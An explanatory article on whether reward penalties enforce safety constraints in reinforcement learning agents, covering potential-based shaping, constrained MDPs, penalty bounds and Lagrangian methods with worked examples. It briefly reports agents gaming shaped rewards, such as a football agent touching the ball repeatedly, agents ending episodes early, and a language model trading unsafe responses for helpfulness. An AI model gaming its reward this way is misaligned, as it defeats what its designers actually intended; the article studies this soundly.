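# Evaluating whether reward shaping enforces constraints in reinforcement learning agents after a fixed training budget

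## What does it mean for a reward to enforce a constraint?

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, to make a sequence of decisions. After each action in its environment, the agent receives a number called the reward, and it adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Designers usually also want the agent to respect limits. For example, a robot should deliver a parcel without hitting anyone, and a controller should keep a plant productive but below a maximum temperature. A common approach is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the agent oversteps a limit, and to train the agent for a set number of steps. This is one form of reward shaping. It is hard to check whether the penalty worked, because an agent will also stay within most limits if it does nothing, or if breaking them would not have earned it more reward anyway.

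### An agent, a goal and some lava

*Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, Girgis and colleagues, 2022), a project at the game company Ubisoft, includes a simple example. A character in a small 3D arena must walk to a green tile. Part of the floor is lava, and the designer wants the character off the lava 99% of the time.

At each step the agent receives a description of its situation, called the state, which gives its position and velocity, the distance to the goal, whether it stands in lava, and where lava lies around it. It responds with an action, which in this task is five numbers that control its speed in two directions, turning, jumping, and pausing to recharge its energy. The policy, written π, is the rule that turns states into actions. It is usually a neural network whose parameters change during training. An episode is one run from a starting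 position until the agent reaches the goal tile or a time limit. The agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching the tile and a small reward for moving closer to it.

The return is the sum of the task rewards over an episode, and the shaped return is that sum with penalties included. Training increases the shaped return, but the designer cares about the return and the time spent in lava.

Most algorithms also discount future rewards, multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. In an example with γ = 0.99 from Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 to an agent that needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 to one that needs 17. Discounting therefore favours speed, but it also shrinks distant penalties. Roy and colleagues trained their arena agents with γ = 0.9, so a penalty for touching lava ten steps ahead counts for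 about a third as much as one incurred now.

The training budget is the number of environment steps (single actions by the agent) that the designer allows before training stops. Roy and colleagues gave each agent 3 million steps when testing hand-set penalties. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning that runs on graphics processors, allowed 500 million. When the budget runs out, the tester takes the policy as it stands, whether or not it has finished learning.

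### Two meanings of reward shaping

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) points out that a reward can define the task and can also provide "bread crumbs" that help the agent learn it efficiently. The arena's small reward for getting closer to the green tile is a bread crumb. Without it, an agent that starts by moving at random might almost never touch the tile, and would have almost nothing to learn from.

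Hints of this sort can backfire. Murphy's example is a football-playing agent that earns a bonus for touching the ball and so learns to touch it over and over instead of trying to win. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, found a form of hint that avoids the problem. The designer assigns a number Φ(s), the potential, to every state, and adds to the reward for each move from s to s′ the term

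F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

These terms cancel along any path, except for a constant that depends on where the path began, so adding them doesn't change which policy is best. They also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, any other kind of added reward may give a worse policy the highest total reward.

That guarantee means potential-based shaping can't serve as a prohibition. Suppose the designer sets Φ to −1 on lava and 0 elsewhere. Stepping onto the lava then gives a shaping reward of −γ, and stepping off at the next move gives +1, which is worth γ after one step of discounting. The two cancel, so if the best policy for the task crosses the lava, it remains the best policy.

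Shaping in the second sense is meant to change which policy is best. The literature uses the same name for both senses, and *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025) notes in a footnote that "reward shaping" sometimes covers arbitrary changes to the reward. Such changes carry no guarantee. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) says this of its own reward terms, including penalties for stagnation, and adds that bonuses given at every step can favour longer episodes. Roy and colleagues describe the opposite effect, in which an agent that keeps losing reward may try to end the episode as soon as possible.

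For constraints, the usual formula is

R′(s, a) = R(s, a) − Σₖ wₖCₖ(s, a).

Here R is the task reward for action a in state s, Cₖ is the cost that records violations of constraint k, and wₖ is a fixed penalty weight. Roy and colleagues used this form with three constraints: keep a marker in view 90% of the time, stay off the lava 99% of the time, and avoid running out of energy 99% of the time. The formula doesn't include these percentages, so the designer has to find weights that produce them.

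The penalty weight needed to make avoiding lava optimal depends on the length of the detour, even when the rule about lava stays the same. In one example, γ = 0.99, the goal gives a reward of 1, and the direct route takes 15 steps, with three lava steps in the middle. If the detour takes 17 steps, any penalty weight above about 0.006 makes it the better choice. If the detour takes 60 steps, the weight must exceed about 0.11, roughly 18 times as much.

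Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue in *Position* that, in deep learning generally, a penalty coefficient sets a trade-off, whereas other people can check whether a model meets a stated level. They accept penalties where the designer has only a soft preference, but object to them when the requirement is not negotiable.

### Writing the limit down

The standard way to state the level explicitly is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, a reward function, and probabilities for the next state that depend only on the current state and action. A CMDP adds one or more costs, each with a threshold dₖ. Write J(π) for the expected discounted return of policy π, and Jₖ(π) for its expected discounted total of cost k:

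Jₖ(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗCₖ(sₜ, aₜ) ].

The problem is then to

maximise J(π) subject to Jₖ(π) ≤ dₖ for every k.

A policy that meets all the conditions is feasible, and the solution is the feasible policy with the highest expected return. An infeasible policy is ruled out however well it does the task, whereas under a fixed penalty, a large enough gain in return can always outweigh the penalty for entering more lava. Many algorithms for CMDPs replace the fixed weight with a Lagrange multiplier, a weight that rises during training while the agent exceeds the threshold and falls while it is below the threshold.

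Definitions differ in how they treat starting states. Roy and colleagues average the cost over all of them, while Tomilin and colleagues require the constraint to hold from each one separately. The second definition is stricter, because an agent that enters the lava only when it starts right beside it could pass the first and fail the second. In their experiments, though, Tomilin and colleagues report a cost averaged over test episodes.

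Thresholds can be hard to read. A total discounted cost of 0.6 means little to a designer, and Roy and colleagues mention earlier work in which researchers first had to train an agent without constraints just to learn what range of costs was normal. Their remedy is the indicator cost, which equals 1 when the event in question occurs and 0 otherwise. The expected total is then

Jₖ(π) = Z × (probability that the event occurs at a given step), with Z = Σₜ γᵗ,

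where the probability gives earlier steps more weight, in line with the discount. Dividing the threshold by Z turns it into a rate between 0 and 1. For an episode of 100 steps with γ = 0.99, Z is about 63, so the opaque threshold 0.63 and the readable one "at most 1% of steps in lava" are the same limit. In practice Roy and colleagues drop the discount here and compare the plain fraction of sampled steps in lava with 0.01. An indicator is also easy to reverse. To require an event instead of forbidding it, the designer uses 1 minus the indicator, and the sign of the penalty stays the same.

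The threshold in CRAX is harder to interpret. Tomilin and colleagues call a policy safe when its total cost per episode stays below 25. In a task with a speed limit, each step over the limit costs 1, but in another task the cost grows with the agent's height above a line. The threshold therefore limits the number of violations in the first task and the accumulated excess height in the second. Rates have a different weakness, because an agent can lower its rate by taking more steps. An agent that crosses one strip of lava and then wanders elsewhere for 200 steps has a lower lava rate than one that crosses the same strip and walks straight to the goal.

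### On average, per episode, or at every step

"Off the lava 99% of the time" describes an average. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists seven ways of writing a safety constraint. The difference that matters most for testing is what the limit applies to.

The CMDP above limits expected cost, which is the most widely adopted form of constraint according to Tomilin and colleagues. This form allows individual violations. The *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) gives the example of a process that must stay below a maximum temperature. The CMDP keeps the expected cost of overheating under a threshold across many episodes, but any single episode may still overheat.

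A limit on probability, or chance constraint, applies to whole episodes. In the version that Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, study, the total cost of an episode must stay within a budget d with probability at least 1 − δ:

P( Σₜ γᵗc(sₜ, aₜ) ≤ d ) ≥ 1 − δ.

With an indicator cost and d = 0, this caps the share of episodes that contain any violation. The strictest kind of limit must hold at every step with probability 1.

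A policy can satisfy one of these demands while badly failing another. For example, two agents whose episodes all last 100 steps could both have a lava rate of 1%. The first touches lava for exactly one step in every episode. The second avoids lava in 99 out of 100 episodes and spends the whole of the remaining one in it.

| Limit | One lava step in every episode | One episode in 100 entirely in lava |
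|---|---|---|
| At most 1% of steps in lava, on average | passes | passes |
| At most 1% of episodes with any lava | fails (100%) | passes (1%) |
| No lava at any step | fails | fails |

An inequality links the first two rows. Wachi and colleagues prove that the probability of at least one violation in an episode is at most the expected number of violating steps, because the chance that any of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate chances. A designer who wants at most 1% of episodes to include a lava step can therefore require an average of no more than 0.01 lava steps per episode. With 100-step episodes, that is 0.01% of steps, which is a hundred times stricter than the original limit and far stricter than necessary for an agent like the second one. Wachi and colleagues also observe that constraints which must hold with certainty usually leave the agent with a lower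 return.

They also separate safety during training from safety afterwards. A penalty does little for safety during training, because the agent typically walks into lava before it learns that doing so is penalized. We can reasonably expect a penalty to make the policy safe only by the end of the budget.

### What a test has to show

Suppose the agent's lava rate is 0.6% after the training budget is spent, and the limit is 1%. The agent satisfies the constraint, at least in the measured episodes, but that alone is weak evidence that the penalty enforced it.

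The agent must also do its task, so counting violations is not enough to judge success. When Roy and colleagues used Lagrange multipliers to impose five constraints at once, the agent learned to satisfy them but failed completely to reach the goal.

A reward enforces a constraint only if it makes agents meet it when they otherwise would not. The constraint must therefore be binding, meaning that an agent trained on the task reward alone violates it. This can be tested by training a control with the same algorithm and budget but with every penalty weight set to zero. Roy and colleagues ran an unconstrained agent in the arena, and it learned the task very quickly but violated all five constraints, so they were binding there. If the control had kept its lava rate under 1%, the penalty could not be credited with keeping it there. Tomilin and colleagues also train the standard algorithm PPO on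 the task reward alone. They train each method ten times with different random seeds and test each final policy on 128 episodes. The penalty must also bring the agent within the limit. One that cuts the lava rate from 30% to 4% has clearly changed the agent's behaviour but has not enforced a 1% limit.

When a test does come out at 4%, the fault can lie in three places:

1. The best policy under the penalised reward is the wrong policy. The weight is too low, say, and crossing the lava pays. More training will only make the agent better at crossing it.
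2. Training did not reach the best policy within the budget. Roy and colleagues stress that current deep learning algorithms come with no guarantee of finding the optimum, so that even a correct reward can produce the wrong behaviour. Murphy gives one common reason, which is that rewards can be too rare for the agent to find.
3. The measurement misled. Results in reinforcement learning vary a great deal from run to run, as Murphy warns, and rare events make matters worse. A policy that spends one episode in fifty entirely in lava has a rate of 2% if its episodes are equally long, yet a test of ten episodes will show no lava at all about 82% of the time.

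The first fault calls for a different reward, the second for a larger budget or a better algorithm, and the third for more test episodes or training runs. The violation rate alone is not enough to identify which fault is present. One fault can also make another harder to detect. For example, a half-trained agent that has not yet discovered the shortcut through the lava will pass a test that it would fail after more training with the same inadequate penalty.

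## Can a fixed reward express a constraint at all?

Even if training finds the policy that earns the most reward, that policy may violate the constraint. Whether a better penalty weight can prevent this depends on the kind of constraint. If violations are never allowed and the agent always has a way to avoid them, a large enough fixed penalty is sufficient. If the constraint limits an average and so allows some violations, there may be no weight that works. These arguments concern the best policy under a given reward, and mostly leave aside whether an agent can find that policy within its training budget.

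### Potential-based shaping keeps the ranking of policies

The terms of potential-based shaping, F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), cancel almost completely. Along a path s₀, s₁, …, s_T, their discounted sum is

Σₜ γᵗ[γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)] = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), for t from 0 to T − 1.

The potentials in the middle cancel because each appears twice with opposite signs. For instance, the first move adds γΦ(s₁) and the second subtracts it. If the task never ends and Φ is bounded, the term γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks to zero, leaving only −Φ(s₀), which is the same for every policy that starts in s₀.

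The shaping therefore preserves the whole ranking of policies by return, not only which policy is optimal (Müller and Kudenko, 2025, *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*). No choice of Φ can make the optimal policy meet a constraint it did not already meet.

The same cancellation stops an agent from gaining reward through repetition, the way Murphy's football-playing agent did. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) explains that single moves around a loop may still earn reward, but the agent gains nothing overall by completing the loop.

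When episodes end, the designer must also set Φ to 0 in every terminal state, because the leftover term γᵀΦ(s_T) depends on where the episode stopped. Müller and Kudenko apply the same condition to episodes cut off by a time limit. Suppose that lava ends the episode and the designer gives it a potential of −10. Stepping into it then lowers the reward by 10γ, and no later step makes up for this. This ordinary penalty may well keep the agent out of the lava, but the guarantee about the best policy no longer holds.

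Potential-based shaping can change how fast an agent learns. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, keeps an estimate of the future return for each action in each state. Bahrpeyma describes a 2003 proof by Wiewiora that, if these estimates are stored in a table, shaping with Φ has the same effect on the updates as starting each estimate at Φ(s). Learning speed also depends on the starting values. Müller and Kudenko trained an agent to cross a 25-by-25 grid, using the true optimal value of every state as the potential, which is the most informative choice possible. The agent learned quickly when its estimates started at 0. When they started at −1 or at 1, it had not converged after 100,000 steps.

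Potential-based shaping may therefore lower the violation rate in a fixed-budget test if the best policy meets the limit anyway and the unshaped agent has not yet learned that policy. In that case, the shaping has helped the agent learn the task, and the difference should disappear with a larger budget.

### A limit that allows some violations

Penalties change which policy is best, so they might enforce a limit. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (Szepesvári, 2020) gives an example, small enough to solve by hand, where they fail. It has two states, left and right. The agent can stay in the left state or move right, and once in the right state it can only stay. Each step gives a task reward r₀ and a safety reward r₁, which is the negative of a cost.

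| State and action | Task reward r₀ | Safety reward r₁ |
|---|---|---|
| Left, stay | 0 | 0 |
| Left, move right | 1 | −1 |
| Right, stay | 1 | 1 |

The constraint is that the expected safety reward must be at least 0. To keep the sums short, let γ = 0, so that only the first step counts, and let the agent start on the left with probability 0.8. The only thing left to choose is p, the probability of staying when on the left. Then

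expected return = 0.8(1 − p) + 0.2,

expected safety = 0.2 − 0.8(1 − p).

The second line is at least 0 when p is at least 0.75. The return falls as p rises, so the best feasible policy has p = 0.75 and earns 0.4. It moves right in a quarter of the episodes that start on the left, and the safety reward from episodes that start on the right offsets those moves.

Merging the two signals gives one reward, r₀ + λr₁, where λ is a fixed penalty weight. On the left, staying is worth 0 and moving is worth 1 − λ.

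| Weight λ | Best policy on the left | Return | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | always move | 1.0 | −0.6, infeasible |
| Exactly 1 | any p from 0 to 1 | 0.2 to 1.0 | −0.6 to 0.2 |
| Above 1 | always stay | 0.2 | 0.2 |

A weight slightly below 1 produces an agent that ignores the constraint, and a weight slightly above 1 produces one that earns half of what it could. At exactly 1, all policies tie for best, so the reward does not single out the right one.

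In one sense, λ = 1 is the correct multiplier. At this weight, every policy has an expected total merged reward of 0.4, which is exactly the return of the best feasible policy. At any other weight, the highest achievable total is larger. This agreement between the optimal values of the two problems is called strong duality. It holds for CMDPs in general, but *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) shows that it doesn't guarantee safety. Strong duality guarantees that some policy is optimal for both problems, but not that the other policies tied with it under the merged reward satisfy the constraint.

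The same tie arises whenever a single reward makes a randomised policy optimal. An ordinary decision problem with a single reward always has a best policy that never randomises. A policy that mixes two actions can be optimal in such a problem only if both actions have equal value, and then every other mixture of them is optimal too. But the best policy in a CMDP often has to randomise to use up exactly the allowed cost. Massiani and colleagues construct a case in which the best feasible policy takes a fatal action with probability 0.1. Only a penalty of 10 makes this policy optimal, and at that penalty, never failing and always failing are also optimal. They conclude that penalties alone are ill-suited to tasks that allow a non-zero risk.

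Szepesvári compares a multiplier fixed at its correct value to a rock-paper-scissors player, Bob, who picks each move a third of the time and never changes his play. All of Alice's strategies win equally often against him, so knowing how he plays doesn't tell her how to play. She would have a reason to mix her own moves evenly only if Bob could change his play to exploit her. For this reason, some algorithms keep adjusting the multiplier during training.

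The merged reward also omits the starting probabilities, which the right policy depends on. If the agent starts on the left with probability 0.6 instead of 0.8, the best feasible policy stays only a third of the time, but the weight that produces the tie is still 1. Two designers with different starting probabilities would arrive at the same reward even though they need different policies.

One could object that a safety-critical system should not act at random, and Szepesvári grants that randomised decisions are hard to explain and to account for. If the designer rules them out here, always staying is the only feasible policy, and every weight above 1 produces it, but the agent then earns 0.2 instead of 0.4. Ruling out randomisation also makes the general problem harder, because even checking whether a feasible policy exists becomes NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known.

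### A trade-off with the wrong shape

Even without randomisation, sometimes no weight makes the best feasible policy optimal. Suppose an agent must commit to one of three routes and may take at most 5 lava steps.

| Route | Return | Lava steps |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 10 | 10 |
| Partial detour | 4 | 5 |
| Full detour | 2 | 0 |

The partial detour is the best feasible route, but no penalty weight w makes it score higher than both alternatives. It beats the direct route only if 4 − 5w > 10 − 10w, which requires w > 1.2, and it beats the full detour only if 4 − 5w > 2, which requires w < 0.4.

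Ramirez and colleagues give a continuous version, in which the task is to minimise cos x for x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin x at or below a limit ε. As x grows, cos x falls and sin x rises, so the solution is at the limit, where x = arcsin ε. For ε = 0.5, this is x = π/6, and cos x is about 0.87.

The fixed-penalty version minimises cos x + c sin x. On this interval the curve is shaped like a hill, so its lowest point is always at one end. If c is below 1, the minimum is at π/2, where sin x is 1 and the limit is badly broken. If c is above 1, the minimum is at 0, where sin x is 0 but cos x is 1, its worst value. Setting c to the correct Lagrange multiplier, about 0.58 for ε = 0.5, doesn't help, because the right answer is then at the top of the hill, the worst point under the penalised objective.

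A fixed weight can reach only trade-offs on the convex envelope of the curve relating objective and cost, roughly the outline of a string stretched around that curve. No weight reaches the parts of the curve that dip inside this outline. Checking for such a dip requires knowing the curve near the cost limit, and Ramirez and colleagues observe that this already requires solving the constrained problem.

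If the objective and the costs are convex and Lagrange multipliers exist at the constrained solution, that solution also minimises the weighted sum with those multipliers as weights. It is the only minimiser if the objective is strictly convex, meaning that its graph has no straight segments.

This condition also explains what went wrong in the two-state example. If an agent can randomise freely, its return and costs are both linear in how often it takes each action in each state. Linear functions are convex but not strictly convex, so the correct weight makes the right policy optimal, but not uniquely so. The same happens with the three routes if the agent can randomise. An agent that flips a coin at the start of each episode to choose between the direct route and the full detour averages 5 lava steps and a return of 6, which is better than the partial detour. At a weight of 0.8, this coin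 flip ties with always taking the direct route and always taking the full detour.

Neural networks don't offer even this much. Their return is generally not a convex function of their parameters, which are what training actually adjusts.

Ramirez and colleagues exempt from their criticism the classical penalty, which applies only to the excess above the threshold. It works in their own example. With ε = 0.5, minimising cos x + c·max(0, sin x − 0.5) gives exactly x = π/6 for any c above about 1.73. A reward can't easily do the same for a limit on an average, because whether the average exceeds the threshold depends on all the episodes together and can't be determined from a single step. The designer could add a running count of lava steps to the state and penalise every lava step after the fifth, but that would penalise every long crossing, including those the average allows.

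### A limit of zero

When no violations are allowed and the agent can always avoid them, the constrained problem becomes an ordinary decision problem with the unsafe moves removed. Such a problem has a best policy that doesn't randomise, and the designer no longer needs an exact penalty, only one large enough to make every unsafe move worse than some safe one.

Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, calculated how large that is. One of their examples is a car approaching a pedestrian. At some point the car is so close and so fast that braking no longer helps, although it has not hit anyone yet. They call such a state irrecoverable. Their result rests on four assumptions:

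- The current state and action fully determine the next state.
- Every task reward lies between r_min and r_max.
- An agent that enters an unsafe state stays there forever and receives −C at every step.
- From an irrecoverable state, the agent reaches an unsafe state within H steps, whatever it does.

H is therefore the longest possible delay between the point of no return and the violation. Under these assumptions, every optimal policy that starts in a safe state stays safe if

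C > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max.

The proof compares the best case after an unsafe move with the worst case after a safe one. After an unsafe move, the agent receives at most r_max per step for H steps and then −C at every step forever, for a discounted total of at most [r_max(1 − γᴴ) − Cγᴴ]/(1 − γ). After a safe move, it can stay safe forever and receive at least r_min per step, for a discounted total of at least r_min/(1 − γ). Requiring the second total to be larger than the first and solving for C gives the bound.

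For task rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the per-step penalty must exceed about 0.11 if H = 10 and about 1.73 if H = 100. These figures look small because the penalty repeats at every step forever. If the episode ends at the violation instead, the designer must apply the whole penalty at once, which means dividing the per-step figure by 1 − γ. The single penalty must then exceed about 10.6 for H = 10 and about 173 for H = 100.

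The required penalty grows exponentially with H because the agent collects rewards before the punishment arrives, and discounting shrinks a distant punishment. With γ = 0.9, the discount factor that Roy and colleagues used in the arena, H = 100 would require a penalty of about 37,600 per step. The bound depends on the level of the rewards as well as their range. If they lie between −1 and 0 instead of 0 and 1, the bound rises by exactly 1, since being stuck in the unsafe state must now be worse than receiving small negative rewards indefinitely.

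Massiani and colleagues prove a similar result and add that any penalty above the minimum works equally well in theory. They also show how strongly the minimum depends on the task reward. Their example is a simplified satellite with a thruster, which must neither crash nor drift out of radio range. They solved it exactly on a grid, with γ = 0.6:

- When only the target orbit earned a reward, the best policy was already safe from every state where safety was possible, and any positive penalty was enough.
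- When the satellite earned 1 for being near the right height, whatever its speed, the penalty had to be 111. The reward also went to satellites that were passing through too fast to be saved.
- When the reward instead discouraged high speeds and use of the thruster, the penalty had to be 136. Some safe states had become so costly that failing looked better.

A designer who adds helpful hints to the task reward can thus make an old penalty too small without touching it.

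Thomas and colleagues tested their bound on four simulated robots that earn rewards for moving forward and must not fall over or, in one case, touch the ground with their head. They removed the usual bonus for staying upright so that the task reward would not already encode the safety rule. Their algorithm learns a model of the robot's movements and computes C from the rewards seen so far, with H set to 10. Over five runs per task, it matched or exceeded the return of several other safe learning methods with a fraction of their violations. The same algorithm with C = 0 learned about as efficiently but violated the rule more often, which is good evidence that the penalty reduced violations. However, they counted violations over all of training, and a low count doesn't establish that the final policy is safe. They also couldn't know whether the true H was below 10.

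### Where the guarantee weakens

Chance is the most obvious difficulty. If even the most careful action sometimes leads to a violation, a larger penalty lowers the value of careful and careless actions alike. Thomas and colleagues sketch an extension to random environments. They call an action acceptable if the best policy after it has a probability below p of ever reaching an unsafe state, and they assume that every unacceptable action leads to a violation within H steps with probability at least q. Their formula for C gives a usable penalty only if qγᴴ is larger than p. But they also note that q can't be larger than p, so the condition never holds and the sketch gives no workable penalty as it stands.

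The proofs treat the value of each state as a separate number, so lowering the value of unsafe states doesn't change the value of safe ones. But a neural network shares its parameters across all states, so a huge penalty can distort its estimates everywhere. Massiani and colleagues leave open whether any finite penalty guarantees safety for neural network policies. They also warn that very large penalties can lead to poor exploration, and expect the smallest sufficient penalty to be the best choice in practice.

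Some popular algorithms, such as soft actor-critic, also add a bonus for entropy, a measure of how random the agent's choice of action is. A number called the temperature sets the size of this bonus. The best policy under such an objective gives every action some probability, including the unsafe ones. In *Viability of Future Actions*, Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025) prove that no finite penalty then reproduces the constrained solution exactly, but a large enough penalty comes arbitrarily close. Once the penalty exceeds a finite threshold, the most likely action in each state is the same as in the constrained solution. A tester who samples actions from the policy may therefore record violations that disappear when the agent always takes the most likely action.

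The entropy bonus also breaks the tie in Szepesvári's example. At a temperature of 0.1, a weight of about 1.11 makes staying with probability 0.75 the single best policy. But the designer would already have to know the answer to calculate that weight, and an agent that always takes its most likely action would stay every time and earn 0.2.

### Learning the penalty from value estimates

Designers rarely know H or the exact range of rewards, so *ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2023) has the agent estimate the penalty itself. The paper considers undiscounted tasks that end when the agent reaches either a goal or an unsafe state. It defines a safe policy as one that minimizes the probability of ending in an unsafe state, which still makes sense when chance rules out perfect safety.

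One of their examples shows why the size of the penalty matters. Each step gives a reward of -1, and the unsafe state is nearer than the goal. If entering the unsafe state also gives -1, the best policy goes straight there, because that ends the episode and avoids further negative rewards. If entering it gives less than -2, the best policy goes to the goal.

Their "Minmax penalty" is the reward

min{ R_min, (R_min − R_max) × D/K }

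for entering an unsafe state, where R_min and R_max are the smallest and largest task rewards. D, the diameter, is the largest expected number of steps that any policy can take to end the episode. K, which they call controllability, measures how much the agent's choices affect its chance of ending safely. It is 1 if the environment is deterministic and the agent can reach a safe goal, and it approaches 0 as chance takes over. The penalty is therefore larger in environments where episodes can last long or where actions have unreliable effects.

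Nangue Tasse and colleagues prove that any reward below this value makes the optimal policy safe, whatever the task reward. They also state that any reward above it makes the optimal policy unsafe, but this can't be true of every task. If reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and everything else gives 0, the optimal policy heads for the goal even with no penalty. The formula is better understood as giving a penalty that is sufficient for every task but larger than necessary for many.

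Computing D and K directly would require knowledge of every policy, so Nangue Tasse and colleagues use the state values that most learning algorithms already estimate. Their algorithm records the lowest and highest values estimated so far, V_min and V_max, then replaces (R_min − R_max) × D with V_min − V_max and sets K to 1. Whenever the agent enters an unsafe state, it receives the smaller of R_min and V_min − V_max as its reward. Each visit to an unsafe state can lower the value estimates and so increase the next penalty. The reward is therefore not really fixed during training, although the algorithm uses no cost threshold.

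They first tested this on a small grid with lava, where a random action replaced the agent's own choice a quarter of the time. When they set the penalty by hand, at values from 0 to 5, small penalties led to unsafe policies and large ones slowed learning. The estimated penalty balanced safety and learning speed well, and it grew when they made the environment more random. The agent's failure rate still rose with the randomness, because the agent started right next to the lava.

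The harder test was a modified task from Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot environments. The robot had to reach a series of goals without hitting obstacles. Nangue Tasse and colleagues added their estimated penalty to TRPO, a standard learning algorithm, and compared the result with plain TRPO and two constrained methods whose cost threshold was 0. Over ten runs each, agents trained with the three comparison methods earned high returns but kept hitting obstacles. Agents trained with the estimated penalty hit obstacles far less often and still learned to reach goals, though with lower returns.

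This is encouraging for fixed-style penalties, but the task suited them because Nangue Tasse and colleagues had changed it so that any collision ended the episode, which is the case their theory covers. They say the method applies only to unsafe states that end the episode. It cannot express a limit such as "at most 1% of steps in lava", and it treats all violations as equally bad.

### Preferences and requirements

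Many limits are really preferences, and a fixed penalty weight can express these. Suppose the operator of a driverless taxi would accept a slightly longer trip to save energy, at a known rate of exchange. The operator has no energy threshold to enforce, so using that rate as the penalty weight makes the merged reward express exactly what the operator wants.

Ramirez and colleagues worry that writing a real requirement as a fixed penalty makes it easy to relax without anyone noticing. Lowering the penalty weight can relax the rule just as much as raising a threshold from 1% to 2%, but the change is harder to see because it looks like routine tuning. Their example is a language model that must never produce an unsafe response. If it is trained with a fixed penalty, it may produce a few unsafe responses in exchange for being slightly more helpful, without anyone having stated that trade-off.

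This argument concerns accountability and doesn't prove that penalties produce worse agents. A team can train with a penalty, publish a threshold separately, and reject any policy that exceeds it. The requirement is then in the test instead of the reward. The team still has to find a penalty weight that produces a passing policy, often by trial and error.

### What the reward hypothesis adds

Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is that every goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single reward signal. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) worked out exactly when this is true. They describe a goal as a set of preferences between possible histories and lotteries over histories. A reward that depends only on the latest step can reproduce these preferences if and only if they satisfy five axioms. Four are the classical axioms of rational choice, and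 the fifth concerns how preferences carry over when the same step comes before both options.

Constraints on averages violate the independence axiom. Under this axiom, if you prefer option A to option B, you should still prefer A when each is mixed in the same proportion with a third option. Bowling and colleagues give a counterexample that is essentially a choice between two trips. The fast trip has a task reward of 1 and a safety reward of −1, while the slow trip has a task reward of 0 and a safety reward of 1. The expected safety reward must be at least 0.

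| Option | Expected task reward | Expected safety reward |
|---|---|---|
| A: fast or slow, with equal chances | 0.5 | 0 |
| B: always fast | 1 | −1, infeasible |
| Half A, half slow | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Half B, half slow | 0.5 | 0 |

A is better than B because B is infeasible. If we mix each with slow trips, both mixtures are feasible and the one made from B is better. No single reward can produce both rankings, because the expected reward of a mixture is always the average of the expected rewards of its parts.

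A penalty can enforce a goal even when that goal breaks an axiom. For example, a rule of "no violations ever" breaks the axiom of continuity, because a mediocre safe outcome is always preferable to a gamble between a good safe outcome and a violation, however small the risk. Yet a finite penalty enforces that rule under the assumptions of Thomas and colleagues. This is possible because enforcing a constraint only requires the reward to rank the right policy highest, while Bowling and colleagues require it to get every comparison right, including those between two bad policies.

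Abel and colleagues had earlier found simple rules that no reward can express if it depends only on the current state and action. Bowling and colleagues summarise one in which an agent with two states and two actions must choose a different action in each state. Similarly, a robot might be allowed to pass obstacles on the left or the right, so long as it always uses the same side. If always passing on the left and always passing on the right are both optimal, then either side is optimal at every obstacle, so switching between them is optimal too. A reward can penalise switching if the state also records which side the robot chose first.

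More information of this sort doesn't remove the difficulty with averages. Limits on expected cost belong to a wider class of goals defined by a convex function of how often a policy visits each state and takes each action. In general, no single fixed reward captures such goals. They can instead be written as a two-player game in which one player improves the policy and the other keeps changing the reward.

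## How do constrained methods adjust the penalty during training?

Constrained methods start from the cost threshold instead of a penalty weight. They measure the agent's cost during training and adjust the penalty accordingly. Most are versions of the two-player game just described.

### The Lagrangian method

The Lagrangian method rewrites the constrained problem as

max over π, min over λ ≥ 0, of J(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d).

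One player chooses the policy π to maximize this expression, and the other chooses the multiplier λ to minimize it. If the policy's expected cost is above the threshold d, the second player can lower the expression without limit by raising λ. If the cost is below d, the second player's best choice is λ = 0, which makes the expression equal to the return. The first player's best choice is therefore the feasible policy with the highest return, which is the solution of the CMDP.

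In practice both players move in small steps. Each round of training goes as follows:

1. Run the current policy for some episodes and estimate its cost J_C.
2. Update the multiplier: λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C − d)), where η is a step size.
3. Improve the policy with an ordinary learning algorithm, using the reward R − λC.

The threshold matters only in step 2. In step 3 the agent receives an ordinary penalised reward. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes λ as a learned price of violation.

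Suppose the limit is 5 lava steps per episode, η is 0.02 and λ starts at 0. With invented lava counts, four rounds might look like this:

| Round | Lava steps per episode | Excess over 5 | New λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | +10 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 12 | +7 | 0.34 |
| 3 | 6 | +1 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 2 | −3 | 0.30 |

With η = 0, the multiplier would keep its starting value however much lava the agent crossed, which Ramirez and colleagues point out is a fixed penalty. If the designer tightened the limit from 5 steps to 2, every excess in the table would grow by 3 and λ would climb faster. A fixed weight would stay the same because it doesn't depend on the limit.

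The cost used to update the multiplier can differ from the one in the reward. In *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018) trained simulated robots to keep the average force of their motors below a limit. The policy learned from a discounted penalty on force at each step, because standard algorithms handle discounted sums well, while the multiplier was updated using the actual average. This lets the designer state the limit in the units used in the test.

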